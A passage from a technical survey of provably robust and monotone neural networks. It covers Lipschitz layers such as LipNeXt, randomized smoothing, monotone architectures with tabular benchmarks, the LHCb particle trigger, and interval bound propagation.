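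Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layer avoids the inverse. It takes the absolute value of each entry of θᵀθ, sums each row, and divides each column of θ by the square root of the corresponding sum. For θ = [1, 1; 0, 1], the product θᵀθ is [1, 1; 1, 2], with row sums of 2 and 3, so the columns are divided by √2 and √3. The singular values fall from 1.62 and 0.62 to 1 and 0.41. The layer therefore meets the Lipschitz limit of 1, but it shrinks inputs along one direction to 41% of their length. If the columns of θ are at right angles to each other, the off-diagonal entries of θᵀθ are zero and the result is exactly orthogonal. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), experiments show that training brings these layers close to orthogonal.

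Residual layers start from the input and subtract a correction. The convex potential layer computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x. In higher dimensions, the layer takes a step of gradient descent on a convex function, and a short enough step never moves two points further apart. A later version, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), replaces ‖θ‖² with sums like those in the almost-orthogonal layer, so that each neuron gets its own scaling.

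A third approach, manifold optimisation, enforces the constraint in the optimiser. The weights start out orthogonal and stay orthogonal because each update is a rotation. The optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would change lengths, then applies a matrix exponential to turn the rest into a rotation. In two dimensions, for example, the update only changes the angle of the matrix.

Computing the matrix exponential used to be too slow for large networks. Hu and colleagues noticed that large networks need small training steps, for which the first few terms of the exponential's power series are enough. For a rotation of 0.035 radians, stopping after the squared term lengthens a vector by about two parts in ten million. A thousand such steps could still lengthen it by 0.02%, so the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data.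 Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

Another approach leaves the weights free and penalises the product bound. Kuang and colleagues do this with an activation that outputs both the cosine and the sine of each input, which preserves the length of every small change because sin² + cos² = 1. In handwritten-digit classification, it had the lowest training loss at seven of ten Lipschitz limits, although test accuracy was between 98.0% and 98.8% for every method and limit. The gain was clearer in networks that compress and reconstruct images, under a limit of 1 in a learned measure of distance. Earlier Lipschitz networks did little or no better than principal component analysis, a standard linear method, while the new ones had 12–24% less error. The earlier networks' extra error therefore came from their construction and training rather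 than from the limit.

### How the loss function sets the trade-off

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can still have tiny margins, and then its certificates are useless. To get larger margins, engineers change the training loss. They subtract an offset m from the correct class's score during training, and divide all the scores by a temperature t. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss becomes

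t · log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)),

where M is now the correct class's lead over the other, which is negative if the image is misclassified. Choosing m = √2·L·ε asks the network for a radius of ε.

The temperature t determines which images most influence training. Take m = 0.4, a secure image with a margin of 0.6 and a weak image with a margin of 0.1. An image's influence is the rate at which the loss falls as its margin grows. At t = 0.05 this rate is 0.02 for the secure image and almost 1 for the weak one, so training works almost entirely to raise the weak image's margin. At t = 1 the rates are 0.45 and 0.57. Training then raises the margins of secure and weak images alike, and it can leave a difficult image with a small margin if that makes many easy ones more secure. A higher temperature therefore tends to increase certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy, the accuracy on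 unmodified images.

Dividing the scores by t also divides L by t, so an engineer can set the trade-off through L instead. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results from *LiST* for networks trained with different limits and no offset. The second column gives the margin needed to certify a radius of 36/255, calculated from the formula for R.

| L | Margin required | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Under attack at 0.5 |
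|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 3.2 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 6.4 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 25.6 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

At L = 128 an image needs a margin of 25.6 to be certified, but the loss is practically zero once the margin reaches 10, so training does little to increase it further. At L = 1 the margins are so small that even certified images continue to affect the weight updates. This bound is too tight, since L = 4 gives higher clean and certified accuracy.

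The last column suggests that the certificates at large L are very conservative. With L = 128, the network withstood attacks of radius 0.5 on 32.8% of images, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary network, yet its certificates cover almost no images even at radius 0.14. Attacks can miss the worst perturbation, so the true share of images on which the network is robust may be lower.

An offset instead raises certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. *LiST* adjusts L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. With no offset, this gave 86.6% clean and 34.5% certified accuracy. With an offset of 3, clean accuracy fell to 76.9% and certified accuracy rose to 63.1%. More recent losses are more selective. The one used for LipNeXt sets the offset according to the closest rival class, and the one used for BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network, puts less weight on images whose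 margin already exceeds the target.

### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues published LipNeXt in January 2026 to answer the criticism that Lipschitz networks do not benefit from size. They avoid convolutions and attention, which in its standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant. They prove that a convolution on one channel, with the image wrapping round at its edges, preserves lengths only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, trained by manifold optimisation. Its activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

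Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also reduced it, to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where things are in the image.

The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, show the effects of both size and data. A diffusion model produced the generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
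|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-orthogonal | 136M | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236M | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet | 68M | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68M | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

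Without generated images in training, the almost-orthogonal network's certified accuracy at the largest radius is 5.7 points higher than that of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower. SLL also beats LipNeXt at that radius, although Hu and colleagues mention only the almost-orthogonal network. A user who cares only about large perturbations might reasonably prefer either network to LipNeXt when no extra data is available.

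Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radii of 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images to the training data fixes this. It raises certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt and 12.0 for BRONet. Both then certify more at that radius than the almost-orthogonal network does without generated images, so their shortfall was mostly due to a lack of data. With the extra images, doubling LipNeXt to 512 million parameters adds 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at 108/255.

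On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues train a separate model for each radius. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
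| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 8 points more than LiResNet and more than doubles its clean accuracy. At the smaller radius, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than BRONet does with generated images, despite being 23 times larger. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. Generated images might widen the gap, but nobody has reported LipNeXt's ImageNet results with them.

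Hu and colleagues also varied the network's shape on 400 of the ImageNet classes. At a depth of 32 layers, making the network four times wider, which takes about 16 times as many parameters, steadily raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a fixed width, extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers. Large models are still practical to train. The 1-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 10.5 for the much smaller BRONet, whose Fourier transforms cannot use fast low-precision arithmetic. However, low-precision arithmetic makes the guarantee less certain, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

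No later 1-Lipschitz network appears to have overtaken LipNeXt on ImageNet, but higher CIFAR-10 figures exist. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding et al., 2026) reports 90.1% clean accuracy and 78.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at radius 0.42. The method feeds images through a pretrained network and fits a Gaussian distribution to each class in its output. However, the theory requires the pretrained network's local Lipschitz constant, which the paper only estimates from sampled gradients. This estimate can be too low, which would make the radius too large, so the certified figures are not proven as LipNeXt's are.

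### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether a robust classifier has to be less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that it does. In the paper's example, the label is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features each have a mean equal to a small multiple of the label and a standard deviation of 1.

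Suppose there are 900 weak features and the multiple is 0.1. Averaging them divides the noise by 30, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time, more often than the strong feature does. But an attacker who moves each weak feature by 0.2 can reverse the sign of the average, which makes this classifier almost always wrong.

No other classifier can avoid the problem. After the attack, most positive examples have a positive strong feature and weak features that point to negative. The 5% of unmodified negative examples whose strong feature is wrong look exactly the same. A highly accurate classifier has to label those negative, so it also gets the attacked positive examples wrong. A classifier with an error rate of δ on unmodified examples has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so one that is 99% accurate on unmodified examples is right on at most 19% of attacked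 ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

This argument depends on an attack large enough to make one class look like the other. The weak features of the two classes differ by 0.2 on average, and the attacker can move each feature by exactly that amount. But in the photographs that Yang and colleagues measured, images with different labels were several times further apart than the usual attack could move them.

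Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Pay attention to your loss* that 1-Lipschitz functions can represent any two-class decision boundary. Given any classifier, let F(x) be the distance from x to its boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by r changes this distance by at most r, so F is 1-Lipschitz, and it makes the same decisions as the original classifier. Because F is a single score, the certified radius is |F(x)|, which is exactly the distance to the nearest input with a different decision. In principle, therefore, a Lipschitz limit does not reduce accuracy, and the certificate need not be conservative.

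That result does not guarantee a minimum radius. The decision boundary of the ResNet-56 described earlier comes within about 0.07 of one image, so a 1-Lipschitz function with the same decisions could certify a radius of at most about 0.07 at that image. The result also assumes that a network can represent the distance function and that training can find it.

Brau and colleagues describe two density theorems about which functions these networks can represent. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) proved that networks using GroupSort, which sorts neuron outputs within groups, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Their proof limits the largest change in any single coordinate and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean distance used for certified radii. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved a similar result for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU. Both theorems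 concern functions with a single output on a bounded set of inputs, and they guarantee that a suitable network exists but give no method for training it. The residual connection matters because, as Anil and colleagues showed, a plain stack of ReLU layers with norms of at most 1 cannot reproduce the absolute value exactly, whereas the one-input residual layer described earlier computes −|x|.

The two positions are compatible. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the weak features, multiplied by 30, is a 1-Lipschitz function and is 99.9% accurate. Its typical certified radius is 3, while the attack has a Euclidean length of 6. Tsipras and colleagues show that there is a limit on what any classifier can achieve at a given radius, and Béthune and colleagues show that requiring a Lipschitz bound does not lower that limit.

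Which side matters in practice depends on the data. Emmanouilidis and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Pal and colleagues, state that a robust classifier exists if each class concentrates on a small set of inputs and rarely comes within twice the attack radius of another class's set. This condition is hard to check for photographs because nobody knows those sets.

For CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, the evidence suggests that learning, rather than the Lipschitz limit, restricts accuracy. The networks in the *LiST* table differ by 25 points in clean accuracy. But rescaling the scores turns a function with L = 128 into one with L = 1 that makes the same decisions, so the difference must come from training. The largest LipNeXt, trained with generated images, has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, about the same as the 93.0% that an ordinary ResNet-18 reached in the *LiST* experiments using only real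 images. Prach and Lampert certified almost all the training images at radius 1 but did much worse on new ones.

Accuracy lost because of learning can still be impractical to recover. Prach and Lampert had to double the data for each gain, and Brau and colleagues cite a similar pattern for networks trained to resist attacks without a certificate. The best of these networks used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The fitted trend implies that approaching its ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations.

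### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, provides a certificate without restricting the network. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ imposes a Lipschitz bound. For example, a classifier that labels a number x "positive" whenever x is above zero has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at zero. With noise added, the probability of a positive label rises smoothly as Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Applying Φ⁻¹ to this probability gives x/σ, a line with slope 1/σ.

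Brau and colleagues explain that this holds for any classifier, however erratic. If p(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x gets a certain label, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. With two classes, the certified radius is therefore

R(x) = σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of the winning class. In the example this equals x, the exact distance to the boundary. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 80% of the votes has a radius of 0.42, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16. More noise increases the radius for a given vote but makes each copy harder to classify, so σ plays a similar role to the temperature and offset of a Lipschitz network.

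Nobody can compute p(x) exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. The sample size therefore caps the radius even when the vote is unanimous. At σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.75, 2,000 certify 1.35 and 100,000 certify 1.91. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, or up to 1,000 expected errors per million certificates. Hu and colleagues consider even that rate too high for security-critical uses. A Lipschitz network's certificate involves no sampling, so it avoids this source of error.

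In return, smoothing certifies many more images. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report 56.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.14, using 2,000 runs of the network per image. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% with one run. The gap is wider at radius 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, while two smoothing methods listed by Emmanouilidis and colleagues certify 54.3% and 67.0%. These two methods first remove the noise with a diffusion model, and they took 26 and 36 minutes per image, compared with 3 minutes for ordinary smoothing. Because smoothing methods are slow, researchers usually test them on 1,000 images or fewer, which makes the figures less precise.

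Smoothing can use any pretrained network, so some of its advantage may come from a better network rather than from the certificate. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* examines both effects in a task where the network labels every pixel. With a different network for each method, on street scenes at radius 0.1, the Lipschitz method certified 81.8% of pixels in about 0.1 seconds per image, and smoothing certified 83.1% in about 62 seconds. At radius 0.17, smoothing's lead grew to 7.5 points. The researchers then applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz network, on photographs of pets. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples per image to beat the Lipschitz bound, so its certificate can be tighter but requires a lot of computation.

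Some newer methods reduce the number of runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a local linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the runs further by weakening the guarantee. Without training a new network, they calibrate a quick test on sample images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test after an attack has changed their label. Certifying an image then takes one run, plus 50 for the majority vote that decides its label. Counting both correct and incorrect labels, the test approved 56% of ImageNet images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Because the 5% limit is an average, it guarantees nothing about any particular image, and the errors could be concentrated in a single class.

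## Monotonicity

A Lipschitz bound limits how far an output can move, but not in which direction. A lender may need a guarantee that a higher income never worsens an applicant's credit score. A model is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others held fixed, never lowers the output. If the output should fall as the input rises, the engineer reverses the input's sign. A model can be monotone in all its inputs or only some. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support.

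A "monotone operator" is something else. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, build invertible networks from layers F that satisfy

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ μ|x − y|², with μ > 0.

This means that the change in output never points against the change in input. With more than one input, this property does not imply monotonicity in each input, nor does monotonicity in each input imply it. The map F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) meets the condition with μ = 1, yet raising x₂ lowers its first output. The map that swaps two inputs is monotone in each, but changing its input by (1, −1) changes its output by (−1, 1), which is the opposite direction.

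### Two corners instead of a search

Take a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

On the unit square, the network f(x₁, x₂) = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) rises with slope 2 in each input until x₁ + x₂ reaches 1, and with slope 1 after that, so it is monotone in both inputs despite its negative weight. Two evaluations at opposite corners therefore give its exact range, from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 1) = 3. Bound propagation gives −1 to 4 because it treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same sum. With 100 monotone inputs, the box would have 2¹⁰⁰ corners, but two evaluations would still be enough.

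Suppose the model also has an input t, between 0 and 1, that adds |3t − 1| to the output. The two corners now give the range only for a fixed t. Testing them at both ends of t's interval suggests a range of 1 to 5, but the true minimum is 0, at t = 1/3. If all we know is that the slope in t is at most 3, we have to test 15 values of t to find the minimum to within 0.1. For the same accuracy, two such inputs require 30² = 900 combinations, and three require 45³ = 91,125. A solver can be faster than a grid, but its worst-case running time also grows exponentially with the number of such inputs.

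Most models are monotone in only a few inputs. In COMPAS, a standard dataset for predicting whether people who have been arrested will reoffend, researchers treat 4 of the 13 inputs as monotone. Corner evaluation is therefore most useful when the non-monotone inputs are known exactly, as when a lender is unsure of an applicant's income and debts but knows the other inputs.

### Nonnegative weights and the convexity problem

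The oldest construction uses nonnegative weights and nondecreasing activation functions, which make each neuron, and therefore the whole network, monotone in its inputs. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises how Runje and Shankaranarayana adapt this to partial monotonicity. They fix the signs of the first-layer weights on the monotone inputs, leave the other weights in that layer free, and make all later weights nonnegative.

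With ReLU, this construction can produce only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. The inputs to the first layer's ReLUs are linear in x, and therefore convex. Adding convex functions with nonnegative weights gives a convex function, and so does taking the maximum of a convex function and zero. The rest of the network uses only these two operations, so every neuron and the output are convex in x.

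The example network bends downwards where x₁ + x₂ = 1, so no network of this kind can match it. Its values at (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1) are 0, 2 and 3. A convex model's value at the middle point is at most the average of its values at the other two. If the model is never wrong by more than ε, then 2 − ε ≤ 1.5 + ε, so ε is at least 0.25 however large the network is. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of √x on the interval from 0 to 1, which every such network misses by at least 1/8 somewhere. The model is also convex in the non-monotone inputs, because the proof allows first-layer weights of either sign, so it cannot represent a risk that peaks at a middle value of some input.

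Engineers used to avoid this problem with bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers of neurons that switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold are enough to approximate any continuous monotone function. But bounded functions are nearly flat over most of their range, which slows training, and they prevent the network from continuing a trend beyond the data.

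Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that ReLU also works if the layers alternate between it and its reflection, −ReLU(−x) = min(0, x). ReLU is flat on the left and its reflection is flat on the right, so together they can bend a function either way. Four layers are again enough. On the unit square, the example network becomes

f = x₁ + x₂ + 1 + min(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

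which has no negative weights. In their practical version, each weight may have either sign, and the sign selects the activation. A weight of 2 gives 2·max(0, x), while a weight of −2 gives −2·max(0, −x), which equals 2·min(0, x). Both rise with x, so training can choose the direction of each bend without breaking the guarantee.

A construction that can approximate every monotone function may still need far more neurons than an unconstrained network. Mikulincer and Reichman describe a monotone function that an ordinary threshold network can approximate with a number of neurons polynomial in the number of inputs, while a network with only nonnegative weights, which keeps every neuron monotone, needs exponentially many. The function comes from circuit theory, and nothing suggests that credit scores or fuel consumption behave like it.

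### Min-max networks, lattices and Lipschitz networks

Sill's min-max network (1998) divides linear functions with nonnegative weights into groups, takes the maximum within each group, and then takes the minimum over the groups. The maximum produces upward bends and the minimum produces downward ones. With s = x₁ + x₂, the example is min(2s, s + 1). These networks can approximate any monotone function, but Liu, Han and colleagues report in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) that they do not work well in practice. One likely reason is that a single linear function determines the output at each input, so each training example adjusts only that function.

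A lattice stores a value at each point of a grid and interpolates between them. It is monotone if the stored values never fall from one grid point to the next. In the example, the values at the corners of the square are 0, 2, 2 and 3, so interpolation gives 1.75 in the centre, where the true value is 2. A finer grid would reduce this error. But even the coarsest grid has 2ᵈ points for d inputs, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices that each use only a few inputs.

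Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network g whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ, and add a linear term:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotone inputs).

The slope of f in each monotone input then lies between 0 and 2λ. In the example, λ = 1 and g = min(s, 1). The layers of g resemble the 1-Lipschitz layers used in classification, but the limit on slope has to apply to each input separately. A Euclidean limit would restrict the length of the whole gradient, which rules out some monotone functions. With λ = 1 and two inputs, for instance, f is flat in both only if g has slopes of −1 and −1, and that gradient has length 1.41, above the Euclidean limit of 1. The extra term adds almost no computation, and the exponential lower bound does not apply because g can have negative weights. However, the engineer has to choose λ, and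 f cannot rise faster than 2λ in any monotone input.

### Certifying or correcting an ordinary network

These constructions restrict the model before training. Training an ordinary network and dealing with monotonicity afterwards leaves more freedom but requires a solver. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying its robustness.

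Liu and colleagues check the sign of the slope by mixed-integer programming, which optimises over continuous and whole-number variables together. In the example network, let z₁ and z₂ be 1 if the corresponding ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. The slope in either input is then 2z₁ − z₂. The second ReLU is on only when s exceeds 1, and the first is then on too, so the pattern z₁ = 0, z₂ = 1, which would give a slope of −1, never occurs. The solver searches only patterns that some input can produce, finds no negative slope, and certifies the network. Checking only the signs of the weights would not have certified it. In one network that Liu and colleagues certified, 43% of the paths from input to output had a negative product of weights, so the method can certify models that the nonnegative construction excludes.

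Liu and colleagues' training loop penalises negative slopes at 1,024 random points per step, runs the solver, and multiplies the penalty by 10 if the check fails. The check takes less than four seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. In deeper networks the slope contains products of the on/off variables, and three hidden layers of 20 neurons produce 20³ = 8,000 such products. They therefore split deep networks into two-layer blocks and require each block to be monotone. This is stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotone even if its blocks are not.

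In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) present COMET, a tool that corrects each prediction without changing the network. Suppose a network values houses with 2, 3 and 4 rooms at $300,000, $280,000 and $320,000. For the three-room house, a solver searches all smaller but otherwise identical houses and finds the higher value of $300,000, which COMET returns instead of $280,000. The corrected function, called the upper envelope, is always monotone because a larger house is compared with everything a smaller one is compared with, and more.

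If the real system is monotone, this correction cannot increase the worst-case error. Suppose the network is never wrong by more than e. The envelope is at least as high as the network's prediction, so it is at most e too low. It also equals the network's prediction at either the same input or a smaller one, and that prediction is at most e above the true value there. Because the true value at the original input is at least as high, the envelope is at most e too high. But if the fall from 300 to 280 is real, any monotone model must be wrong by at least 10 at one of the two houses.

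Each corrected prediction takes up to a few seconds, which is too slow for uses that need fast predictions. Searching the whole input space for a single violation took about 48 minutes, because neither of the two inputs is fixed in advance. Sivaraman and colleagues also add the violations they find to the training data, but this removed only 62% of the violations at test inputs on average, so a guarantee still requires the envelope.

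### Accuracy on tabular data

The table compares monotone models on five standard datasets. The last row comes from *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), whose networks have a trainable monotone curve on each connection. The other rows are from Sartor and colleagues. The columns for Blog Feedback (comments on blog posts) and Auto MPG (fuel economy) show errors, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy in per cent.

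| Model | COMPAS | Blog Feedback | Loan Defaulter | Auto MPG | Heart Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 68.5 | 0.176 | 63.7 | – | – |
| Min-max | 67.8 | 0.163 | 64.9 | 10.1 | 75 |
| Deep lattice | 67.9 | 0.161 | 65.1 | 13.3 | 86 |
| Nonnegative, sigmoid | 69.3 | 0.154 | 65.2 | 10.3 | 89 |
| Certified after training | 68.8 | 0.159 | 65.2 | – | – |
| Lipschitz plus linear | 69.3 | 0.160 | 65.4 | 7.6 | 90 |
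| Sign-selected ReLU | 69.5 | 0.149 | 65.4 | 7.3 | 94 |
| Monotone curves | 69.6 | 0.154 | 65.5 | 6.7 | 90 |

Newer constructions do better than min-max networks and lattices, most clearly on the two small datasets, Auto MPG and Heart Disease. On COMPAS, all the accuracies are within two points of each other. With about 1,200 test cases, an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the COMPAS results are not a reliable ranking of the best models. COMPAS also does little to test expressive power, since Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% with only 37 parameters.

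The activation function may explain some of the older losses. Liu and colleagues gave their nonnegative network the same structure as their own ReLU network, and it scored 67.3% on COMPAS and 0.168 on Blog Feedback. Sartor and colleagues used sigmoids and got 69.3% and 0.154. Convexity, rather than monotonicity, may therefore have caused much of the loss, though the two groups also trained their networks differently.

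Boosted trees come last on Loan Defaulter, but *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) calls monotone boosted trees the de facto standard in credit modelling and cites a benchmark in which deep networks did no better than boosting on credit data. This table alone is therefore not enough reason for a lender to choose a neural network.

Every model in the table is monotone, so we can't tell from it how much monotonicity itself worsens predictions. Sivaraman and colleagues did include an unconstrained network. The first two rows below show mean squared error, and the last two show accuracy.

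| Dataset | Unconstrained | Envelope only | Retrained, with envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.81 |
| Boston house prices | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.07 |
| Heart Disease | 85% | 85% | 86% |
| Adult (income) | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The envelope alone made little difference to accuracy, even though up to half of the Auto MPG inputs violated monotonicity before the correction. Retraining on the violations reduced the error on both regression tasks. Auto MPG has only 398 cars, and a constraint that matches the real system can make up for scarce data, as passivity did for the mass-spring system and the robot arms. The evidence is weak, because the results varied by 2 to 3 units between the three splits of the data, and retraining also replaces some labels with averages of nearby predictions, which could itself reduce overfitting. The ablation bound limits only the loss of accuracy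 from such a constraint, not any gain.

Krasnov and colleagues report a far larger gain on artificial monotone polynomials with six inputs. Their monotone network had an error of 0.05, while the same kind of network without the constraint had an error of 16,063. The polynomials' values lie between 0 and 1, so the unconstrained network failed completely. An ordinary network with some regularisation would be a fairer comparison.

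### The LHCb particle trigger

LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, records proton collisions about 30 million times a second but can store only a small fraction of them. Software called the trigger selects which to keep and permanently discards the rest. One part, the topological trigger, looks for particles containing a beauty quark, which typically fly about a centimetre before decaying. It has used Nolte and colleagues' Lipschitz-plus-linear network since the data-taking period Run 3 began in 2022.

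The physicists wanted monotonicity so that the network would not reject undiscovered particles that might travel unusually far before decaying. In the simulated training data, many of the far-travelled candidates are background, such as particles produced in collisions with the detector itself, so an unconstrained network learns to reject candidates that have travelled very far. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) requires the score to rise with measures of momentum and displacement. For decays into two charged particles, this covers four of the nine inputs. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (Schulte, Delaney and colleagues, 2023) gives the Lipschitz limits as 1.75 for two-particle decays and 2.0 for three-particle decays, small enough that ordinary measurement error cannot change the score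 much.

In a simplified version with two inputs, Nolte and colleagues found that the monotone models kept a nearly constant share of particles with lifetimes above a few picoseconds, but lost a few per cent of the signal overall. Delaney and colleagues compared the two-particle network with an unconstrained one of the same size on a simulated decay that was not in the training data. The monotone network kept more of the candidates that had travelled furthest and about as many of the others. They set the thresholds so that each network kept the same overall share of the signal, between 60% and 90%. Any loss of accuracy from the constraint would therefore appear as extra background, which this comparison does not measure.

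The monotone network also kept fewer candidates at the largest distances. Its guarantee holds only if the other inputs stay the same, but they vary in real decays. At long distances, the unconstrained inputs can look more like background, which lowers the score.

*Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the new trigger outperforms the boosted trees used in Run 2. The two differ in model type as well as constraints, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of monotonicity. The Lipschitz limit separately improves robustness, which Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measured in networks without monotonicity in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*. In normal conditions, their muon and electron identification networks performed the same as unconstrained ones. When they shifted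 two simulated muon stations by 20 mm in opposite directions, far more than they expect in practice, the constrained network identified 83% of muons, compared with 75% for the unconstrained one. A tighter limit would have made the networks more robust to such large shifts but less accurate in normal conditions.

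## Networks trained to be easy to verify

The structures so far describe how a model behaves. Engineers can also impose structure that is unrelated to the real system and is chosen only to suit the method of proof. This can work because two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

### Bounding a two-neuron network

The clipped line used earlier, which rises from −1 to 1 with slope 3 and is flat on either side, is itself a ReLU network with two hidden neurons:

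f(x) = ReLU(3x + 1) − ReLU(3x − 1) − 1.

Suppose we want to bound f for x between −1 and 1. The true range is −1 to 1. Interval bound propagation (IBP) finds a range for each neuron and combines the worst cases:

1. The first neuron's input, 3x + 1, lies between −2 and 4, so its output lies between 0 and 4.
2. The second neuron's input, 3x − 1, lies between −4 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2.
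3. Therefore f lies between 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 and 4 − 0 − 1 = 3.

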